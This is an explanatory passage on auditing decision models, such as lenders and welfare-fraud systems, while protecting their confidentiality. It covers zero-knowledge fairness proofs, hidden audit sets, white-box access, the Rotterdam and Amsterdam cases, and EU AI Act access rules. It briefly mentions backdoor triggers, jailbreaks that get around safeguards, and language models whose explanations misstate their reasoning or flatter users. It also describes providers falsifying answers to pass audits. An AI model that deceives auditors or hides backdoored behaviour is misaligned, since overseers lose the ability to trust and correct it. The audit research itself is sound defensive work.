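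In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies fill this gap themselves with a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of people doing good-faith research on their models. That year, the US Copyright Office considered a narrower protection, which would have exempted research on bias in generative AI from the ban on bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It recommended against the exemption, partly because it found that the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' own controls rather than the ban.

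The European Union has gone further for large online platforms, requiring them under the Digital Services Act to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting such data independently. These rights cover only very large platforms and search engines, so they would not help a researcher who wanted to send test applications to a lender.

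## Audit methods that reveal less about the model

Restrictions that stop people from copying a model usually hinder auditors too. Some researchers have therefore redesigned audits so that the auditor can measure a property of the model without collecting the outputs that would help someone copy it.

### Fourier coefficients

One approach is to break the classifier into components and estimate only those that matter to the audit. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) does this with Fourier analysis.

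Suppose a lender looks only at an applicant's group (g is 1 for group A and −1 for group B) and income (i is 1 if high and −1 if low). It approves everyone except low-income members of group B. If 1 stands for approval and −1 for refusal, its rule is

0.5 + 0.5·g + 0.5·i − 0.5·g·i.

The four numbers are the rule's Fourier coefficients. Each measures how closely the answers follow one feature or combination of features. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the coefficient on g equals the demographic parity gap. Here both are 0.5, because the lender approves all of group A and half of group B.

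An auditor can estimate this coefficient by multiplying each answer by g and averaging the results, which is equivalent to the usual comparison of approval rates. This equivalence helps explain why the number of queries the method needs to estimate the gap grows with 1/ε², as it does for random sampling.

Other properties depend on more of the coefficients. To calculate how often the answer changes when each feature flips with 10% probability, the auditor needs all four, and the result is 9.5%. A model with n yes-or-no features has 2ⁿ coefficients, too many to estimate one by one. But their squares add up to 1, so only a few can be large. The auditor estimates the sum of squares for half the coefficients at a time, discards any half with a negligible sum, and keeps splitting the rest until only single large coefficients remain. For these properties, the number of queries grows only with 1/ε.

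Ajarra and colleagues compared their method with random sampling on three datasets and three types of model, and their method estimated the gap with a smaller error in all nine combinations. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the error was 0.006, compared with 0.077 for random sampling. For logistic regression on data about drug use, it was 0.220, compared with 0.254. An error of 22 percentage points is still too large for almost any audit. The published errors for neural networks and random forests are identical on the COMPAS and student data, for both methods. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so those figures may contain a copying mistake.

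The coefficients help the auditor interpret the model. For example, the −0.5 coefficient on g·i shows that income affects the two groups differently. Estimating them does less to keep the model confidential, because the auditor still collects ordinary labels, which someone could use to train a surrogate. The large coefficients also form an approximate copy of the model, and in the example the four terms add up to the lender's whole rule. The provider sees every query, and the auditor has to trust the provider's answers.

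### Bias probes

In Ajarra and Basu's method, the auditor submits a cross-group query, which consists of one person from each group, and the provider returns only the difference between the model's outputs for them. With two groups and a yes-or-no classifier, the answer is +1 if the model approves only the person from group A, −1 if it approves only the person from group B, and 0 if it approves both or neither. If the people from each group are representative, the average answer equals the demographic parity gap, however the auditor pairs them.

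The auditor uses the answers to learn a "bias probe", a function that predicts the difference for any pair. The method keeps a version space, the set of probes consistent with the answers so far, and submits a pair only when those probes disagree about it.

The auditor can then report how the difference varies with a feature. For example, a lender might approve 80% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income applicants in both groups. The average difference would be 0 for pairs with the same income level and 0.6 for pairs in which only the person from group A has a high income. The report would show that the overall gap comes from income. On the COMPAS data, Ajarra and Basu found larger disparities for non-Caucasian people with several earlier arrests. On student data, they found larger disparities between the sexes among students who had failed classes before or spent more time going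 out.

These reports address the complaint that a single fairness figure doesn't show where the bias lies. Ajarra and Basu warn against reading them as causal effects. The reports don't depend on cross-group queries, because an auditor with ordinary labels could calculate the same differences from approval rates at each income level.

The estimates were accurate. For a linear model on the COMPAS data, the error was 0.0000213, compared with 0.000046 for Yan and Zhang's method. Both errors are negligible, since changing one person's label in a dataset of several thousand would move the gap by more than either.

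In a second, more demanding test, the provider tried to hide its bias by falsifying answers with a probability of 40%. The auditor countered this by asking about many similar pairs and taking the most common answer. This method's error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error of an audit that reconstructs the model rose from 0 to 0.074. However, the method's guarantee assumes that every answer is more likely to be true than false. If a provider always lied about one kind of applicant, that assumption would fail and the most common answer about those applicants would be false.

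Robustness also reduces confidentiality, because an auditor who asks about hundreds of similar pairs collects much more information about the model. Overcoming 40% corruption takes at least 377 similar pairs for each pair of interest, by the formula in the paper's appendix. Each neighbourhood of similar pairs held only 256, according to the same appendix, so it is unclear how the experiment met the requirement.

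### What a difference gives away

An auditor can often deduce individual labels from cross-group queries, although Ajarra and Basu argue that these queries protect the model because they don't show the auditor those labels. Suppose the auditor draws both people in each pair at random when auditing the toy lender, which approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

| Answer | What it reveals | Probability |
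|---|---|---|
| +1 | A approved, B refused | 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% |
| −1 | A refused, B approved | 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% |
| 0 | Both approved or both refused | 15% + 35% = 50% |

Half of the answers reveal both labels. In bits, the unit also used for identity leakage, the average answer carries 1.44, compared with 1.88 for two separate labels, a reduction of less than a quarter. An audit of 769 such pairs would estimate the gap as precisely as an ordinary audit of 769 people per group, and would reveal about 770 individual labels.

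Adding groups weakens the protection. With four groups, the auditor sees the differences between all four people's labels, and these determine every label unless the model approves or refuses all four people. If each group had an approval rate of 50%, seven in eight answers would reveal all four labels.

An auditor who can choose the pairs can learn even more. Once an answer of +1 shows that the lender approves someone in group A, the auditor can pair that person with anyone in group B. An answer of 0 then means the lender approves the person from group B, and +1 means it refuses them, so every further query reveals a label. For the same reason, an auditor who learned the correct difference for every possible pair would have a complete copy of any model that approves some people and refuses others. Ajarra and Basu require the auditor to fix the method of pairing in advance, which limits this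 attack if the provider can enforce this requirement.

They acknowledge a related weakness in their theory. Their proof that learning a probe can be much easier than learning the model allows only certain pairs of inputs. If a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin, reversing the sign of every feature always reverses the label. An auditor who could pair an input with its opposite would therefore learn both labels every time, and learning the probe would no longer be easier than learning the model.

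In their experiments, cross-group queries leaked much less than reconstructing the model did. But the leakage measure counted only the labels the auditor saw directly and left out those the auditor could deduce.

Ajarra and Basu also prove that extracting a model from cross-group queries is NP-hard. This means that probably no efficient method can always find a small set of queries, within a fixed budget, that tells all the candidate models apart. Someone copying the model doesn't need the smallest set and can use whatever answers the audit recorded. The proof also covers only the worst case, and some models are easier to extract. If the model is linear, ordinary software can quickly fit a line to the labels that the answers reveal.

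In each of the proof's hard cases, every pair includes one person whom all the candidate models approve, so every answer reveals the other person's label. The problem is hard even though the auditor can deduce every label, so hiding labels cannot be what makes it hard.

A provider could hide far more by adding up the differences over several hundred pairs and returning only the total. The auditor would then have no individual answers to check and would need some other reason to believe the total.

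### Proofs of fairness

Cryptography can supply that reason. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's parameters. The string reveals nothing about the parameters, but the provider cannot later claim it came from different ones. A zero-knowledge proof then lets the auditor verify that the committed parameters satisfy a stated condition, without revealing anything else about them. The toy lender could prove that its gap on a given set of applicants is at most 10 points without disclosing its formula or any of its decisions. If the claim were false, the lender would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

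In *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), each customer receives a decision, a distance and a proof. Anyone whose non-sensitive features are within that distance of the customer's gets the same decision, whatever their race, sex or other sensitive attributes. The proof shows that the provider calculated the distance correctly and made the decision with the model it had committed to.

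For the toy lender, the number is the distance from the applicant to the approval line. An applicant with income 1 and debt 1 would get 0.67, and one with income 0 and debt 0 would get 0.22. The lender ignores group membership in both cases, so a low number may mean only that the applicant is near the line. Customers could easily mistake a low number for a sign of discrimination.

The number also leaks information, because a zero-knowledge proof does not hide the statement it proves. Three customers who pooled their decisions and distances could work out the toy lender's approval line, just as an outsider could from three scores. For a neural network, the number is only a lower limit on the distance, so it reveals the boundary less directly.

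Generating a proof took 1.17 minutes on average for a German credit dataset, and the certificate was 43.5 kilobytes. Customers can check a certificate in seconds. But the networks had only two hidden layers of at most eight neurons each. The method searches the regions in which a network behaves linearly, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be impractical for very large models.

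Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, avoid generating a proof for every customer while the customer waits. Their system has three stages:

1. The provider commits to a model and proves that its gap on a chosen dataset is within the tolerance.
2. Customers submit their applications and receive decisions as usual. Each customer also sends the auditor a commitment to the application and the decision, which the auditor cannot read.
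3. The provider proves that the gap across its customers is within the tolerance, and that a random sample of its records match the customers' commitments and the certified model.

The third stage guards against a provider choosing an easy dataset for the first stage, or certifying one model and using another. If a provider had falsified 1% of its records, checking 300 at random would expose it with 95% probability, whether it had ten thousand customers or ten million. The check could miss a smaller fraud, though, and falsifying even 1% of records could hide several points of the gap if those records all belonged to a small group.

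The auditor learns an upper limit on the model's size, some broad demographic information about the customers, and whether the gap is within the tolerance. The auditor has to trust that the provider hasn't invented customers and isn't colluding with real ones, and customers have to state their group truthfully. The first stage meets the tolerance by setting a separate approval threshold for each group, so a lender could not use it where the law forbids decisions based on group membership.

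*FairZK* (2025) reduces the computation needed for a proof in a different way. It calculates a measure of fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, so the provider doesn't have to prove the model's answer for each person in a dataset. This measure describes the model in general and may differ from the gap between groups of a lender's actual customers.

| System | What the provider proves | Parameters | Proving time |
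|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | A certificate for one customer | 130 | 236 seconds per customer |
| OATH | The gap across customers | 130 | 0.006 seconds per decision, on average |
| OATH | The gap across customers | 42.5 million | 9.7 seconds per decision, on average |
| *FairZK* | A measure based on parameters | 47 million | 343 seconds in total |

The times for OATH are for the final audit, while customers wait about 0.23 seconds for a decision. By comparison, Franzese and colleagues estimate that an earlier system, which doesn't account for fairness, would take about nine minutes to prove a single answer from ResNet-101, a large image classifier.

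Proofs can also cover facts that an auditor cannot learn from outputs. Franzese and colleagues describe an earlier system, Confidential-PROFITT, that lets a provider prove it trained a decision tree or random forest with a particular fairness-aware algorithm. Godinot and colleagues summarise ZKAudit, a 2024 protocol by Waiwitlikhit and others, as a way to conduct audits without revealing the model or its data.

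A proof about a committed model is of little use if customers get their answers from a different one. FairProof addresses this by proving that each decision came from the committed model, while OATH checks a sample of decisions. A single proof about a model's parameters, such as FairZK's, has to be combined with a check of this kind.

A proof also covers only the property chosen in advance. Suppose a lender proves that it approves men and women at similar rates, but its software refuses everyone over 70. The proof is valid, and the auditor can't see the individual decisions that would show the age pattern. An auditor who suspects the pattern can ask for another proof, but needs the lender's cooperation each time. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce leakage and make it harder for the provider to lie, but they can make interpretation harder.

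### Secure computation and trusted hardware

In secure computation, several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. One technique is to split a number into random-looking shares. For example, a customer could split the number 1, meaning membership of group A, into 58 and −57, then give one share to the lender and the other to a regulator. Neither share reveals the customer's group, but the lender and the regulator can calculate with their shares separately and combine the results. Franzese and colleagues describe a method by Kilbertus and others in which a provider and a regulator use such shares to train a fair logistic regression without the provider ever learning any customer's group.

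An audit can work the same way. The provider supplies the model, the auditor supplies the test applicants, and the auditor learns only the gap. Because the provider doesn't see the applicants, it can't adjust its answers to them. It could still supply a model it doesn't use for real customers, so the auditor also needs a commitment or a similar check.

Even an audit that reports a single figure can reveal individual decisions if the auditor can repeat it. Suppose an auditor measures the exact gap for 200 applicants per group, replaces one applicant with someone whose decision is already known, and measures it again. The gap moves by half a percentage point if the two applicants got different decisions and stays the same otherwise, so the auditor learns the decision for the applicant who was replaced. The provider can prevent this by limiting the number of audits or by revealing only whether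 the model passes.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. With homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, a neural network needs at least one encrypted matrix multiplication per layer for each applicant. Godinot and colleagues add that developers often have to adapt the model, for example by replacing some operations with polynomial approximations.

Trusted hardware avoids most of this work. The provider loads the model into a protected area of a processor, the auditor loads the test data, and a program that both have approved calculates the gap. The processor can certify which program it ran. The provider doesn't see the test data, and the auditor sees only what the program was written to report, as with a proof. This limits leakage but doesn't help the auditor interpret the result. Both parties also have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

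### Hiding the audit set

A provider that knows the audit set can pass by changing only a few answers. Godinot and colleagues make this harder with a protocol that hides the audit set among a larger set of inputs:

1. The auditor and provider agree on a large set of candidate inputs.
2. The provider labels all of them and commits to the labels.
3. The auditor picks an audit set at random from the candidates and retrieves its labels without revealing which ones they are.
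4. The auditor calculates the gap and compares it with the tolerance.

The third step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the labels are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the second. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 1, 0, 0 and sends it to the provider. The provider multiplies each label by the matching encrypted entry and adds up the results. The auditor decrypts the sum, which is the second label. The provider can't tell which entry was the 1.

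This adds little overhead. A million yes-or-no labels fit into 128 kilobytes, and retrieving one item from a database of that size took about 1.1 milliseconds and 8 kilobytes of communication. An audit of 400 applicants would therefore take less than half a second, not counting preparation. Labelling all the candidates is likely to add more overhead, because the model has to be run on every one.

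The guarantee is weaker than it may seem. Godinot and colleagues show that a provider can pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ by changing

(d − ε + √(2·ln(4/δ)/n_min)) · N_min

labels, where d is the true gap among the candidates, ε is the tolerance, and N_min and n_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the candidate set and the audit set. The square root is a safety margin, because the provider doesn't know which candidates the auditor will draw. But the theorem shows only that this many changes are enough. A provider may be able to pass with fewer.

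Suppose the toy lender has a gap of 20 points and the tolerance is 10. If the lender knows which 400 applicants are in the audit set, half from each group, it has to change 20 labels (5%) to pass. If the auditor hides those 400 among 2,000 candidates, changing 100 labels (also 5%) would bring the gap among the candidates down to 10 points and give the lender about an even chance of passing. For a 95% chance, it would have to change about 174 labels (8.7%).

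The chance of detection depends on the share of labels the lender changes. With 20 check queries that have known true answers and that the lender cannot recognise, an auditor would have a 64% chance of catching a lender that changed 5% of the labels, and an 84% chance if it changed 8.7%. Hiding the audit set therefore helps because the lender needs a safety margin, which raises the share it changes. The larger number of changes doesn't in itself make detection more likely, because the changes are spread over more labels.

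Godinot and colleagues tested the protocol on providers that tried to hide half of their gap and recognised a fifth of the auditor's 50 check queries. Hiding the audit set raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% for race in the COMPAS data, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for language in the hate-speech data.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. In all seven experiments, the safety margin in the formula was larger than the tolerance, so the calculation had the provider remove its entire gap instead of half. In the COMPAS example, this meant changing 156 labels. A normal approximation suggests that changing about 95 labels would have given the provider the 80% chance of passing that the experiments assumed, and that the auditor would then have caught the provider about 75% of the time.

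The provider also knows all the candidates, so it can treat them better than its real customers. The audit is informative only if the candidates resemble those customers and the auditor can check that the provider treats both groups alike.

The protocol gives the auditor ordinary labels, so the answers are no easier to interpret. Godinot and colleagues say that it reveals no more about the model than an ordinary audit of the same size, because the auditor learns only the labels in the audit set. But private information retrieval, as they define it, only guarantees that the provider can't see which entries the auditor retrieves, so the auditor may still learn about the rest of the database.

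In the paper's version of private information retrieval, the provider stores the labels in a table, and the auditor's encrypted request selects a column. The provider replies with the whole column, encrypted under a key that the auditor holds. The auditor is supposed to decrypt only one entry but could decrypt them all. If the 2,000 labels were in a table with 45 rows and 45 columns, 400 random requests would almost certainly cover every column, and a dishonest auditor could read every label. A stronger technique, symmetric private information retrieval, also protects the entries that the auditor did not request.

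## Access beyond outputs

A zero-knowledge proof covers only the property the auditor thought to ask about. An auditor who doesn't know what to ask needs access to the model's internals (white-box access) or to records of how people built and use it (outside-the-box access). Casper and colleagues make the best-known argument for giving auditors both.

### Five limits of black-box access

The first limit is that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which are worth trying. Suppose a programmer gives the toy lender a backdoor that approves anyone who states a debt of exactly 3.1417. Random applications would almost never trigger it, but anyone who read the code would see it. Casper and colleagues cite research on backdoors and adversarial inputs (inputs crafted to make a model fail), which affect both classifiers and language models. They also cite jailbreaks,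 prompts that get around a language model's safeguards.

They add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Random sampling can still show that a failure is rare, so this limit matters most where a single failure would be a disaster, and much less when auditing a lender's approval rates.

Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately. A lender might run a filter that rejects some applications before they reach its credit formula. Auditors could see a gap between groups in the outputs but not which component caused it. Casper and colleagues give the example of input and output filters, which are commonly used with chatbots.

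Third, audit results can mislead. They depend on the inputs the auditor chose, and a developer who knows the tests can change the classifier's answers to them without fixing the flaw. The warning about systems that pass simple discrimination tests applies to classifiers, while the warning that some tests give a false impression of how new abilities emerge is about language models.

The fourth limit is that explanations computed from outputs are often unreliable. Most of the evidence concerns classifiers. Counterfactuals can fail to identify causes, and a dishonest provider can manipulate explanation tools. Casper and colleagues add that a language model's explanation of its answer tends not to match how it reached that answer.

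Finally, outputs give little help with repairing a model. A developer can retrain the model on the cases it got wrong, but the underlying cause may remain. The most striking evidence comes from language models, where fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo safety measures. This is the weakest of the five arguments for giving outsiders more access, since the provider has to make the repairs and already has the model's internals.

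### What internals and records add

With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for failures. For an image classifier, the gradient shows how to change each pixel to push the model towards a mistake. An auditor without white-box access has to estimate the gradient from many queries. Casper and colleagues draw their clearest evidence from image classifiers, and note that gradients are harder to use on language models because text changes by whole words or pieces of words, not by small amounts.

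An auditor can also alter the model's activations directly. This makes some failures easier to find, but the altered activations may not correspond to any application a person could submit.

White-box access helps most when the auditor wants to show that something is absent. If a lender's neural network has an input field for group membership and every weight leading out of that field is zero, the field cannot affect any decision. No number of random queries could prove this. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter its users' politics. If nothing in its internal representations distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence against flattery than a set of harmless answers. They acknowledge that methods for finding such distinctions are imperfect. Their other main white-box technique, fine-tuning a model to bring out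 dormant abilities, has little relevance to a classifier that approves loans.

Outside-the-box access gives auditors information they cannot get from outputs, such as what data a developer used. They can use training data to trace the source of a bias, and internal test results to learn what the developer knew and which tests are still missing. Casper and colleagues' main examples are large collections of web data in which researchers found hateful and abusive material. These examples are very different from loan decisions, but an investigation in Rotterdam shows that such records matter for classifiers too.

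### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The model used 315 inputs and added up the outputs of 500 decision trees. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how journalists obtained the model file, the source code and the training data.

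To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. They did the same for other characteristics. The table shows some of their findings and the access each one required.

| Finding | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| Changing only gender made the model 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men | Running the model |
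| Changing the language entries made it 2.22 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch | Running the model |
| The training data contained 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880 | Training data and population statistics |
| About half the people in the training data had a fraud label, compared with 21% of recipients whom the city investigated at random | Internal documents |
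| The code included a check for over-represented groups, which the city never ran | Source code and the city's confirmation |

Anyone with realistic records and unlimited queries could have made the journalists' first two findings without looking inside the model. Recorded scores alone, like those in the COMPAS dispute, would have understated the effect of gender. Changing only gender changed the score by almost 0.02, but women's average score in the training data was only 0.01 higher than men's because other characteristics partly offset the effect.

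The other findings required access to more than outputs. Age was the model's most important input, and queries could show that the model gave young people higher scores. But only the training data showed that the model had learned about people under 27 from 52 cases, many of which the city may have selected through tips or targeted investigations.

The journalists still couldn't calculate error rates, because Rotterdam withheld the fraud labels on privacy grounds. They could show that the model flagged women more often, but not whether it wrongly flagged them more often. On the Pulitzer Center's website, the journalists say their access enabled them to "prove ethnic and gender discrimination". This claim is too strong for ethnicity, because they inferred it from language, which is an imperfect proxy.

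Such access is hard to get. The journalists spent nearly two years on it, and Lighthouse Reports (2023), the newsroom behind the investigation, counts more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries. Of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam handed over this much. The city had refused to release the training data but accidentally included real records in the source code of a file of charts. The records had no names or postcodes, but the mistake supports providers' argument that wider access puts personal data at risk.

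### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam developed a similar model and was far more open about it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city chose a type of model designed to be easy to understand. The model used only 15 inputs, none of them explicitly gender or ethnicity. The city gave the journalists the code and documentation, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. Instead, it ran tests that the journalists designed and returned the number of correct and incorrect flags in each group.

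In a trial that had no consequences for applicants, the first version of the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. The city reweighted the cases in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city shelved the model that November.

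The city of Amsterdam had full access to a simple model and was looking for bias, but it found the new disparities only by running the model on new applicants and having investigators check the results. An auditor with the same access to the internals but without those results would probably have missed the disparities.

The arrangement also required the journalists to trust the city, which could have sent them false figures. They saw no sign of this, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

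### The case for outside tests

Internals can be as hard to interpret as outputs. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, each applying up to nine tests in a row, and the journalists learned how it scored people mainly by running it. In Liu and Yang's audit of stroke models, access to the weights barely improved the AI auditor's description of two neural networks. In their earlier study of simulated networks, an AI auditor did equally well with the weights or with queries. They conclude that the ability to calculate mattered more than access to weights. However, the stroke study compared the two kinds of access on only two networks. These had at most two hidden layers of 32 units, and queries may miss more in larger networks.

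Anyone who can query the same model can repeat an output-based test, which is useful because auditors make mistakes. In Liu and Yang's experiment, 60% of the 1,089 problems that the AI auditor reported in a checkable form failed a check on the model, mostly because the effect was real but too small to count. Anyone able to query those models could have found these errors. Readers have to trust an auditor who inspected a model in a locked room. Repeatability is less of an advantage in audits of lenders and employers, which rarely let outsiders submit test applications.

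*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that external researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. A company's own staff know the model best, but may not know how the model affects people.

Deeper access also makes auditors dependent on the provider. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, points out that an outside investigator who wants more than inputs and outputs needs the cooperation of the model's holder. A dishonest provider could hand over a different model from the one it uses. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the supplied model's outputs with decisions real customers received, so white-box audits still need outputs from the model in use.

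Access to the weights also increases the risk of copying, because an auditor who downloads them has an exact copy and does not need to extract the model from its outputs. Casper and colleagues reply that a provider's employees may be a greater risk, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. This suggests that providers can tolerate the risk from auditors, but each auditor still adds to the overall risk.

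Providers have reasons to prefer limited audits, including the embarrassment or legal liability a thorough one might cause. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than source-code access for verifying an AI system's performance, such as input-output auditing. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable for measuring a gap in approval rates, since the source code may show only how a developer trained the model, but it is wrong for the unused bias check in Rotterdam, which no test of the model could have revealed.

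### Experiments on levels of access

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits with three levels of access. They trained one classifier to predict reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health insurance coverage among 221,702 people in New York. In each of 100 random splits, the auditor received data on the 30% of people not used for training. The researchers then reduced the quality of the data to see when the audit would give the wrong result.

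| Access | What the auditor received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group totals | Counts of correct and incorrect predictions in each group, with random noise to protect privacy | Accurate unless the noise was very strong or the sample was small |
| Records with predictions | Individual records, true outcomes and the model's predictions | Reliable with complete data and at least 1,000 people |
| Records without predictions | Individual records, true outcomes, and the type of model and its settings | Equally reliable for the same number of test records, but the auditor also needed records to train a replica |

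Having individual records didn't guarantee a reliable audit. The insurance audit became unreliable after the auditor lost just two or three of the model's least important inputs. Synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) was worse. One well-known generator, PrivBayes, made the models look fair even when the researchers had deliberately created a large gap between groups. Noisy totals from real data were therefore a better basis for an audit than synthetic records, although an auditor with only totals can't investigate causes or check groups that the totals don't cover.

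One of the study's warnings about small samples may be exaggerated. When the true gap was 7 percentage points, more than a tenth of the estimates based on samples of 1,000 people showed the gap in the wrong direction. For a single random sample from one fixed model, the chance of that error should be about 1%, so the repeated resampling in the simulations probably added to the errors.

The study shows which data an auditor needs to measure a gap. None of these auditors saw the models' internals, so the study doesn't test whether access to the weights would help find other problems.

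*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of audits in which the provider evaluates the model on a large sample and the auditor checks a small part of the work. For a margin g, the auditor has to draw on the order of 1/g² people from a real population, but run the model on only about 1/g of them. If a program generates the test cases and the auditor can choose the random numbers the program starts from, about 1/g cases are enough in total. For a margin of 5 points, ignoring constant factors, that is 20 cases instead of 400. The extra access is to the source of the test cases rather than to the model's internals, and it doesn't help an auditor who needs to test real applicants.

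### Secure access and access in stages

An auditor can examine a model's internals without taking a copy away. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard, which a provider can combine.

The technical safeguard is remote access through an interface that runs the auditor's analyses on the provider's computers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any analysis but cannot copy the model's parameters. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, and the provider then runs them on the real model and data.

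This protects large models better than simple ones like the toy lender's, where a single gradient reveals the weights. Casper and colleagues recognise that some results could let an auditor reconstruct a model, and suggest letting the provider object to a particular request and having someone else decide whether to allow it.

The physical safeguard is to bring the auditor to the model. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes two related arrangements. A clean room is an isolated physical or digital environment for analysing sensitive information. A clean team may see confidential information but is kept away from its organisation's competitive decisions. For the toy lender, a clean team matters more than a clean room, because an auditor could memorise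 the lender's three numbers.

Protecting simple models therefore depends mostly on legal safeguards. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest. Similar rules could prevent someone from auditing a lender while advising its competitor.

Different audiences can also receive different amounts of information. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes this approach in EU rules for general-purpose AI models. The public gets a summary of the training content, while companies that build on a model and the authorities receive information that the public does not. In a classifier audit, the regulator could likewise see the weights and the public could see approval rates, much as employers in New York City post a summary of a hiring tool's bias audit.

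Access can also increase as an audit proceeds. The auditor starts with queries, asks for data and documents if the results are suspicious or unclear, and inspects the code or weights only if questions remain. This exposes less of the model in routine cases, but it could miss a backdoor that leaves no sign in the early tests.

### Source code under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives regulators access in stages to "high-risk" systems, which include most credit scoring and hiring tools. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules, and for a bank this is normally its financial supervisor. Article 74, as consolidated in July 2026, requires providers to give these authorities full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need it for their tasks. This access can be remote.

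An authority can obtain source code only by making a reasoned request, and only if both of these conditions hold:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

An authority therefore cannot begin with the source code. It must first either exhaust the available tests or show that testing was insufficient. The article does not mention weights, although a trained classifier's decision rule is in its weights and may not be in the source code.

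The EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019 allows authorities to acquire samples of a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them for evidence. Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do this remotely for AI systems.

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it. If a police, immigration or asylum authority developed the system itself, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only regulators with suitable security clearance may see it.

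These powers will have limited effect for some time, because the requirements they enforce do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, an authority will struggle to show that it needs source code to check compliance with these requirements. A private lender's system already in use by December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

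The same amendments strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems directly. It can enter business premises, examine records, question staff and order a company to provide access to a system and explain it. It can also appoint independent experts to help. Separately, public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authorities.

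### Platform data and the right to an explanation

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to public data and also lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Zaccour and colleagues explain that the platforms must also undergo an independent audit at least once a year and cooperate with the auditors. A platform can object that a researcher's request would expose trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide suitable data.

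People affected by automated decisions have separate rights under the EU's data protection law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case that began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of which personal data the assessment had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and understandable.

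If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The company therefore cannot decide for itself that its secret outweighs the customer's right, but the customer may still not see everything.

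The court suggested that a company could tell a customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the exact nearest counterfactual can reveal the toy lender's whole approval rule. The lender could reveal much less by telling a refused applicant with income 0 and debt 1 that an income of 0.3 would have been enough. A competitor would learn only that the lender approves an applicant with income 0.3 and debt 1, which is no more than an ordinary label reveals. The lender would still have to explain in general how it uses income and debt.
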